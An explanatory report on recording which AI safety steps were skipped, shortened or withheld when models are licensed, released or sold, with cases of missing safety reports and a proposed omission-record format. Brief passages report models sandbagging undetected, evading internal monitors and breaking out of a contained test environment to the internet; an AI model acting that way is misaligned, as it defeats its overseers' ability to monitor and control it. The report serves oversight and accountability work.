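# Recording which safety steps were skipped when an AI model changes hands

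## How models change hands and what the new holder cannot see

AI models often end up with people who neither trained them nor watched them being trained. Companies license models to business partners, publish them for anyone to download, buy the firms that made them and pass them between internal teams. Developing a model includes safety steps, which are planned evaluations, mitigations and training safeguards that measure or reduce the model's risk. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model or last modified its weights, may have completed every planned step, shortened some to meet a launch date, or dropped some entirely. The downstream holder, meaning anyone who receives the model or responsibility for it, usually cannot tell which by examining the model itself.

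### Weights and the stages that produce them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the final values hold what the model has learned. A finished model is therefore stored as a very large file of numbers. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which the US company OpenAI published in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so it fits on an ordinary portable drive.

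The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The table below merges some of the stages, gives testing its own row, and adds where the result of each safety step ends up.

| Stage | What the developer does | Safety steps that belong to it | Where the result ends up |
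|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Collects and cleans text, images and code | Filtering out harmful content and dangerous knowledge | In the weights, as things the model never learned |
| Pre-training | Trains a base model on that data for weeks or months | Few of its own; data filtering takes effect here | In the weights |
| Post-training | Trains further on chosen examples, with rewards and penalties | Training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist trick prompts | In the weights |
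| Evaluation | Tests the model, often between rounds of post-training | Tests for dangerous capabilities; attempts to break the safeguards | In reports, logs and staff memory |
| Deployment | Builds the model into a product and runs it | Input and output filters, monitoring of use, limits on access | In software and staff around the model |

The gpt-oss release included most of these steps. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for an earlier model. In post-training it taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests. It tested the larger model for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and for the ability to speed up AI research. It then fine-tuned its own hostile versions to see how capable an attacker could make the model in biology, chemistry and hacking, and an internal advisory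 group reviewed the results. The deployment row is the exception, because some recipients will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models OpenAI serves itself, according to the model card.

### What travels and what stays behind

The most limited form of transfer is access through an API (application programming interface), where a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines and receives its answers. The customer receives no weights, code or test records. The customer may still take on responsibility, for instance by building a medical product on the model, but the developer's filters and monitoring still apply and the developer can fix the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, outside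 evaluators found that an update to the model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

An open-weight release puts the model's weights on a public site, usually with a licence, a model card and the code needed to run the model. The training pipeline and datasets are usually not included, a point that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* when explaining why "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models. A minority of developers do publish their data and training code. Even then, the developer's control over use does not transfer, because it was never part of the file. Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that many risk-management procedures assume a developer who can restrict access to the model, monitor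 its use and withdraw it. After an open release, nobody can do these things for all copies. Open release also leaves the developer without a feedback path, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) identifies as one way it differs from controlled access. A developer who later discovers that someone skipped a test has no list of holders to warn.

Licensing falls between these two, and what the licensee receives depends on the contract. The best-known case is OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, its long-standing partner and shareholder. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032. Its rights to "research", defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, would end in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. The research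 category excluded architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. A licensee on those terms could keep using weights for two years or more after losing its rights to the methods used to develop them. Those methods would plausibly include how the developer filtered its data or trained the model to refuse requests. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that kept the 2032 date for models and products and made the licence non-exclusive. Neither announcement mentions records of safety tests.

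Buying a whole company transfers the most, usually including the weights, code, training data, test logs and employment contracts, so the buyer can demand any record that exists. But an engineer who knows why a test ended early may still resign before anyone thinks to ask. If the buyer takes only selected assets, the logs or the staff who understood them may also stay with the seller.

When a model moves to a new team inside one company, it crosses no legal boundary and the new team can in principle open every file, but that team inherits only what the old team wrote down. If someone decided in a meeting to cut an evaluation short, the files may contain the completed scores but no sign that others are missing. Outsiders are badly placed to notice the omission. Public knowledge of how developers safeguard and evaluate advanced models is limited, especially for systems that companies use only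 internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Why the weights do not show their own history

Each training step overwrites the same set of numbers, and the final file does not record which data went in or which safeguards the developer tried and abandoned. A new holder can run the model and watch how it behaves, but seeing it refuse dangerous requests and fail tests of dangerous knowledge is not enough to show that someone did the safety work.

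*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to distrust that inference. The researchers trained several mid-sized language models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that touched on dual-use biology; the stricter version of the filter took out about 8% of the pre-training documents. They trained another model on the full data and then applied "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. They then tested all the models on biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. The two safeguards performed about the same. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

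The similarity disappeared once the team fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the dangerous topics did not overcome the filtering. However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models readily used it, while circuit breaking prevented this. None of the models withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

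A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own files needs to know that the developer filtered the training data. A company that plans to connect the model to a search engine cannot rely on filtering alone. Neither can learn what it needs from the original test score, which may also be unreliable. On the standard version of this biology test, a model can get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues had to remove questions that models could guess.

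Anyone with the weights can run the fine-tuning test, which did distinguish the two safeguards, and a careful recipient should do so. But the recipient has to know which danger to test for, and poor performance has more than one possible cause. A model may lack knowledge of virology because the developer filtered it out, because the model is small, or because the training data never contained much of it. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the effect to filtering because they had also trained a matching unfiltered model for comparison, which a downstream holder rarely has.

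Filtering is also the step a holder would most like to confirm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. But even a statement that the developer filtered the data would leave questions open. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and that comparing models is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

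Inspecting a model's weights directly, instead of its behaviour, is of limited help. Researchers can sometimes tell from weights alone that one model descends from another, but this does not show which safety steps were carried out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes the kinds of access that an outside examiner might have. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, and white-box access adds the model's internals. Training data, training details, logs and internal documents require a separate kind, "outside-the-box" access. Someone who downloads a model therefore has white-box access to it but may have no information about how it was developed.

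*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. The exercise doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed, and most downstream holders receive only the weights.

Safeguards that ran outside the model pose a simpler problem. An output filter, for example, is a separate program that checks the model's answers before a user sees them. If the developer transfers only the weights, the recipient doesn't get the filter, and nothing in the file shows that there was one. Even if the developer supplies a filter with the weights, users can trivially disable it, according to Casper and colleagues. Test results can also mislead, because the developer may have measured how often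 the complete product, including its filters, gave harmful answers, and the recipient has only the model. Later changes to the weights make old test results an even less reliable guide to the current model.

### Four documents that might carry the history

The model's history isn't stored in its file, so it has to be recorded in a separate document. Four kinds of document are in use or under development, and each was originally designed to answer a different question.

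A model card is meant to help people choosing a model judge how well it will work for a given purpose and where it might fail. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format because these people had no way to understand a model's systematic effects before deploying it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) recommends that a card cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations.

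A bill of materials lists what is inside a product and where the parts came from. Software makers adopted machine-readable versions in the 2010s to track open-source licences and, later, security flaws. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes extending them to the datasets, weights and methods behind AI models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever must decide whether the system is safe enough can examine the reasoning as well as the test scores.

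An audit trail lets people check, often after an accident, who did what to a model and when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of events and decisions, from data use and fine-tuning to deployment and incidents.

Current documents give a new holder an incomplete record of safety work. Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025. Six mentioned safety-related curation of training data, in passages ranging from a sentence or two to a dedicated section. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and none of the ten mentioned training designed to resist such tampering. The researchers warn that "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing. The developer may have taken a step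 without reporting it, considered it and dropped it, or never thought of it. Most of these documents list the steps the developer took, but a new holder also needs to know which ones the developer omitted.

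## Documented cases of skipped, shortened and unreported steps

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers released several prominent models without the safety report that journalists and researchers expected. A missing report can mean that the developer skipped the tests, ran them but kept the results private, or ran them on a different version of the model. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened unless the developer explains, and developers often explain why there is no report without making clear which tests they ran.

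People expect safety reports largely because the companies promised them. In July 2023, Google and other leading developers pledged at the White House to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists what Google agreed to include, such as the safety evaluations it had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. Companies made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies were still supposed to share those details with their home governments, so a government may have results that were never published.

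### Omissions that the developer disclosed

Outsiders can be most certain that a developer skipped a step when the developer has said so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers had published about their leading models by late 2025. It found that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had focused on biological risks when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that neither Anthropic nor outside evaluators had assessed chemical risk. Google ran five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two because of security concerns about internet access.

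These omissions are small, and a downstream holder can act on them. A chemicals company that wants to build on Claude Sonnet 4.5 can see that it has to arrange its own tests. Google also explains in its note why it dropped the two tasks, so a reader has less reason to suspect that the results were alarming.

### Tests on another version

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive version for the hardest tasks. It published a system card, a longer model card that covers a whole deployed system, only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Pro it published scores on some capability benchmarks and no safety results. It had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. OpenAI may have tested the safety of both Pro versions internally, but it has published nothing that lets outsiders confirm this.

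OpenAI's statements about earlier Pro versions suggest an explanation. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card, saying that both used the same underlying model. Later that year, it explained in the GPT-5 system card that the Pro version of GPT-5 was the ordinary reasoning model in a setting that uses extra computation to work through each question several times in parallel. OpenAI considered its existing results "strong proxies" for this setting and did not rerun most of the safety evaluations. It did test the Pro version on biology, because the ordinary model was already close to the company's "High" risk threshold there and extra computation can raise scores.

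There is a reasonable case for relying on the ordinary model's results, because any customer can imitate a Pro version fairly well by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. A thorough test of the ordinary model should already allow for this. But OpenAI's exception for biology implies that relying on those results becomes unsafe near a threshold, so a reader needs to know how close the model was in each field. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI also says it treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. On that view, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives a holder of GPT-5.4 Pro a minimum but does not show how much the Pro setting adds.

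When OpenAI released o3-pro, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher there, argued that if the company had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should just say so. OpenAI did roughly that for GPT-5, but it appears not to have repeated the explanation for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

The question came up again in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and planned a Pro version for paying subscribers (The Next Web, 2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention a Pro version in any heading of its chapters on model safety, robustness, alignment and monitorability. This is weak evidence that the card leaves Pro out, because a single sentence in the body could cover it, as one did for GPT-5. A business customer would benefit from asking OpenAI which version produced each score.

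Google has similarly relied on an older model's results. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, users appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its evaluation of the predecessor. Applying a predecessor's results to a new model assumes more than applying GPT-5.4 Thinking's results to GPT-5.4 Pro, since a new model normally has new weights.

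A developer can make clear in one line that it ran its final round of safety evaluations on the version of the model it released. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had done so, but its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes no such statement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows shorter testing. When OpenAI updates a model, it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to decide whether the model needs more mitigations or a revised report. At least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it treats a report update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A customer who stays on the older model could then be relying on an outdated report.

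### Results that came late or incomplete

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that Google still had not published a card a week later. The company also did not answer when asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or US government AI safety institutes, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

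Google published a technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, and critics complained that it was short on detail. By late 2025 the Future of Life Institute could list published tests of the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, hacking skills, ability to do AI research and capacity for deception. The tests showed that the model had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks, which would have interested anyone who built on it early. It had not reached the capability level that the warning is meant to anticipate. These documents support Google's statement that it had tested the model, but they don't show how much of the testing came before the launch.

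OpenAI had also been late. Earlier in 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the system card weeks later.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. Its representatives did not respond when Fortune asked whether a system card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said that it had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

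According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a model card dated 20 August 2025 shows that xAI had tested Grok 4 on biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, deception and persuasion. This supports what Hendrycks had said in July. However, xAI did not classify the results under a safety framework, and the institute found no mention of tests of whether the model could automate AI research. It is unclear from the card whether xAI skipped those tests or ran them without reporting them.

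Meta said it had conducted expert-designed evaluations of whether its Llama 4 models could help attackers with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but as of late 2025 its documentation did not disclose the evaluations' methods or scope. A downstream holder therefore has only Meta's word that the evaluations took place and cannot judge whether they were adequate.

### Releases with no evidence either way

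OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This may well be consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But the reply leaves open whether OpenAI ran its usual safety evaluations, ran fewer of them or relied on results from an earlier model. A company that builds a product on GPT-4.1 needs to know how the model handles harmful requests, whether or not it counts as a frontier model.

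For Chinese models this kind of uncertainty is the normal situation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the figures, which Reuters reported in October:

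| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that it could match to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The developers could have tested any of the 857 models privately, so the count doesn't show how many went untested. It also starts in 2021, two years before the White House pledges, and combining the years hides any recent improvement. Even so, anyone choosing a model from these nine developers will usually find no safety results for it.

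In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, released evaluations of 15 Chinese models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as "medium risk" and three as low risk. But CAICT has anonymised most of the test results it reports, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that has downloaded a Qwen model may therefore know that CAICT tested the family but be unable to find out how its own model did.

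In a late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cybersecurity tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Future holders can check a release against such a policy, but it does not supply the missing results for models that people have already downloaded.

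### Disagreements about which steps were due

In some cases the test results are public, and the dispute is over what the developer had to do next. In August 2025, xAI published a fuller version of its safety framework, stating that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, according to Model Republic. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Anyone can compare the score with the limit, so a downstream holder can see that xAI made an exception.

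OpenAI faced a similar complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said a High rating required specific safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

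OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule. Fortune noted that OpenAI had written in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability and had completed the company's full testing and governance process, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Someone who had read only the framework could reasonably have expected safeguards that OpenAI considered unnecessary.

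### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. SB 53 is a California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegations on 14 September.

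The dispute concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its obligations under SB 53 and European rules. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It uses tiers from one to three to indicate how dangerous a model's capabilities are. OpenAI published the framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards assigns the model a tier in any category or has a section for any of the four categories.

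OpenAI did assess these models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says this is not a substitute, because the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that California lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them. The omission was awkward for OpenAI because the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

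OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with the law and said it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulations.

The complaint is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's transparency than as proof that it broke a specific promise. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. A reader could fairly expect those details to include the tier, but OpenAI never explicitly promises there to publish the tier of each model, and it says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach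 to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no separate tiers for it, and its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

The missing tier matters little for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that further evaluations had led the company to rate Astra "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without needing human direction at every stage. The newer framework defines Tier 3 in almost the same way.

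Loss of control has no equivalent, although OpenAI published much relevant evidence. The system card has long chapters on alignment and on monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning). It also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In adversarial testing, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and OpenAI wrote that it "can sometimes evade our internal monitors when asked". OpenAI had added monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers used the model with tools.

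These findings fall close to the line between two tiers. A Tier 2 model can "reliably" evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning, and matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes evades monitors but does not state whether it considers this reliable enough for Tier 2. On 9 September, before the Fortune article appeared, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment chapter that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The addition is listed in the card's change log.

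As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation. People outside OpenAI still cannot tell whether the company assigned tiers to the three models but kept the tiers private, or never assigned any.

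## How to record a step that was not done

Google left two RE-Bench tasks out of its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and readers could tell because RE-Bench is a fixed set of seven. With most model cards, readers can't tell whether a test was left out because they don't know what else the developer meant to run.

To find a skipped step, a downstream holder needs a list of the expected steps and a complete list of the steps carried out. If the second list is incomplete, a step missing from it may be one the developer carried out but never recorded.

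Software makers rely on the same logic when they list components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from more than a dozen countries, explains why the list should be comprehensive. When customers hear of a new security flaw in a component that isn't on the list, they can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them only if the list is complete.

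### Where the list of expected steps comes from

The most obvious source is the developer's own safety framework, which fits its models and lists the risks the developer worries about. But the developer writes the framework, can revise it, and may word it loosely. Loose wording is partly why OpenAI and its critics could disagree about whether the missing tiers for GPT-6 Astra were an omission.

A law or government policy can supply a list of safety steps that the developer doesn't control. For US federal agencies, the White House Office of Management and Budget did this in a memorandum directing them to implement "minimum risk management practices" for high-impact AI. The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. The list binds agencies that use AI but not the companies that train models. It is also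 general, so a week of testing and a year of testing both count as testing before deployment.

Technical standards have a similar weakness, although a shared standard would at least let a buyer compare two developers against the same list.

The most useful list for a downstream holder is a test plan that the developer registers in advance by giving a dated copy to someone outside the project before testing starts. The plan can include the method, the number of testers, the weeks allowed and the model version. Of these sources, only the plan is likely to reveal a shortened step, because nobody can tell that one week of testing was cut from six without knowing that the developer had planned six. Registering the plan also makes it harder to drop a test quietly after a disappointing early result. A developer could start with the steps in its framework and the applicable law, then add these details.

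### How existing formats mark missing information

Bills of materials already have markers for gaps. In a major change, CISA's 2026 edition says that an author who leaves out required information should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. CISA also wants authors to have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have redacted, and it allows recipients to treat a bill of materials as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component. An author who admits to withholding something therefore gives the recipient grounds to ask for it or to reject the document.

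SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), one of the two formats in wide use, distinguishes a confirmed absence from a lack of information. In version 3.0.1 of the specification, authors use NONE only to assert that there is nothing to list (SPDX, 2024). A copyright field marked NONE means that the package contains no copyright notice. According to the *Individual* entry for NONE in an older version, authors should use it only with "sufficient evidence".

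NOASSERTION is much weaker, because an author may use it after trying and failing to find the answer, after making no attempt, or when deliberately withholding information. SPDX adds that readers should infer nothing from the deliberate use, and it treats an empty copyright field as equivalent to NOASSERTION. If NOASSERTION were used for a safety test, recipients could not tell these three cases apart, though each calls for a different response. A recipient could help search for a lost log, ask a developer who never looked to check, or negotiate with one who is withholding the answer.

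SPDX also has a "testedOn" relationship, which links a model to the data used to test it. An author could presumably combine it with NONE to assert that nobody had tested the model on any dataset. This would not work for most developers, who run some tests and skip others.

The other widely used format, CycloneDX, lets an author describe the completeness of a whole list. Version 1.6 defines "complete" to mean that no further items are known to exist and "incomplete" to mean that more do exist. "Unknown" usually means that the author tried to find everything but could not confirm that the list was complete. The default is "not specified", so an author who ignores the field makes no claim. This solves the problem of the second list, since a developer could declare that its list of the safety steps it performed is complete, but an "incomplete" label doesn't identify what is missing.

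CycloneDX has another part, called declarations, that comes closer to an omission record. The file's author can include a standard or another set of requirements and link each requirement to claims, counter-claims and evidence. An assessor scores how far the claims meet each requirement, from 0 to 1, and adds a written rationale and any mitigation strategies. Each piece of evidence can have a named reviewer and an expiry date. A developer could enter its test plan as the requirements and score a skipped test at 0. But a test that the model failed might also score 0, so a reader would need the rationale to tell the two apart.

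Authors can also use CycloneDX to describe each step in making a product. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, which covers version 1.7, mentions AI model training and third-party audits among the processes they can describe, and it distinguishes "declared" from "observed" processes. Comparing a declared testing process with the observed one would reveal a missing step. In version 1.6, though, a task has fields for its start and end times but none for whether anyone skipped it or why.

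Security notices known as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) deal with one known flaw at a time. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires every statement to give a product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier who declares a product "not affected" must justify it, for instance by stating that the vulnerable code is not present. A supplier who declares it "affected" must include an action statement, which should describe how to deal with the flaw. "Under investigation" is explicitly temporary. Readers must not assume any status for a product that has no statement.

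These rules would suit safety steps. A developer who marks a biology test "not applicable" is making a reassuring claim, like a supplier who marks a product "not affected", and should have to give a reason.

### Waivers and deviation reports

None of these formats was designed to record who decided to skip a safety step. Spaceflight and medicine have procedures for that. NASA's project-management rules allow a requirement to go unmet with documented permission. NASA calls this permission a deviation if it is granted before the requirement is under formal change control, and a waiver if it is granted afterwards. The timing matters for AI too. A developer who drops a test while drafting the plan may have found a better one, but dropping it in the week before launch suggests that the developer ran out of time.

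In clinical trials, the approved protocol lists the expected steps, and a "deviation" is a departure from it, often one that nobody authorised. Under international guidelines on good clinical practice, investigators document deviations and explain the important ones. If a clinic misses a blood test because a patient didn't turn up, the trial still needs a note of the missing result. AI developers also miss steps by accident, so a record should allow for omissions that nobody approved.

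US federal agencies already use waivers for AI. They may exempt a particular system from one of the minimum practices if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", according to the government technology news outlet FedScoop. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, according to the National Law Review's summary of the policy.

FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories of AI uses, and that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in force. The waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department wrote in the space for independent review that its chief AI officer had waived the practice, so a reader can identify the system, the missing step and the official responsible. This is the clearest example, but the department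 did not class the tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver.

### The fields of an omission record

The record below combines these formats and procedures, but it is not an adopted standard. Of the formats described here, CycloneDX declarations come closest to it. A developer could put most of the fields into a CycloneDX file, which also accepts custom entries.

| Field | What the developer writes | Closest existing practice |
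|---|---|---|
| Step and planned method | The test, mitigation or training safeguard, with its planned length and size | Clinical trial protocols; requirements in CycloneDX |
| Status | Done, shortened, not done, not applicable, unknown or withheld | The single status in VEX; CISA's split between unknown and withheld |
| Model version | The exact file tested, and whether it is the file released | The file fingerprint in a bill of materials |
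| Reason | Why the status is anything other than "done" | Justifications in VEX |
| Approver | Who accepted the omission and when, or "nobody" | NASA and federal AI waivers |
| Substitute measure | What the developer did instead, or "none" | Mitigation strategies in CycloneDX |
| Remaining risk | What the missing work might have found or prevented | Partly covered by risk entries in CycloneDX |
| Trigger | The date or event that will make the developer do the step | Expiry dates for evidence in CycloneDX |

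A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from its contents. If the tested file and the downloaded file have different hashes, the test was run on a different version. The record as a whole should also include a date, its author's name and a reference to the plan it follows.

"Done" means only that the developer carried out the step as planned. A test is done even if the model fails it, and the result belongs in the test report. "Unknown" means that the author of the record cannot establish what happened. The reason field should then describe where they looked, which avoids the ambiguity of NOASSERTION.

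The status "withheld" needs the most care. It means that the developer knows whether it carried out the step but declines to tell the recipient. If the developer ran a biological weapons test and is keeping only the results secret, the status is "done" and the results are withheld. The recipient then at least knows that the developer ran the test. Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but those reasons rarely justify hiding whether a test took place.

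### A worked example

Suppose a company publishes Tarn, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The company registered a plan with eight safety steps before testing began. The released file is the fourth release candidate, RC4.

| Planned step | Status | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hazardous biology from the pre-training data | Unknown | Would affect every version |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Done | RC4 |
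| Test knowledge of dangerous biology | Done | RC4 |
| Test hacking ability | Done | RC4 |
| Test for deception | Done | RC4 |
| Test the output filter supplied with the weights | Done | RC4 with filter |
| Have ten outside testers attack the safeguards for six weeks | Shortened to one week | RC3 |
| Fine-tune the model for harm and repeat the biology and hacking tests | Not done | None |

For the five completed steps, the company can add a link to each test report and stop there. The other three need full entries.

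| Field | Outside attack testing | Harmful fine-tuning test | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Launch moved forward by five weeks | Final training round used the computing budget | Data team left; the filter's code survives but no log shows that anyone ran it |
| Approver | Head of product, 2 May | Chief scientist, 9 May | Nobody |
| Substitute measure | Three days of automated attacks on RC4 | None | None |
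| Remaining risk | Slower attacks may succeed; nobody outside has tested RC4 | Users may be able to remove the refusals cheaply | The model may have dangerous knowledge that its refusals hide |
| Trigger | Remaining five weeks of testing to finish by 31 July | Before the next version, or after a credible report of misuse | Recovery of backup logs or contact with a former team member |

A buyer of the company would start with the data filtering, because the evidence may become harder to find after the sale. It could ask for the old backups and the name of whoever led the data team, and make both a condition of the deal. It would also know that it was taking on five weeks of outside testing and a fine-tuning test, and could budget for them or ask for a lower price. The head of product is listed as the approver and presumably wanted an early launch, so the buyer should find out whether anyone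 responsible for safety agreed to the shorter test.

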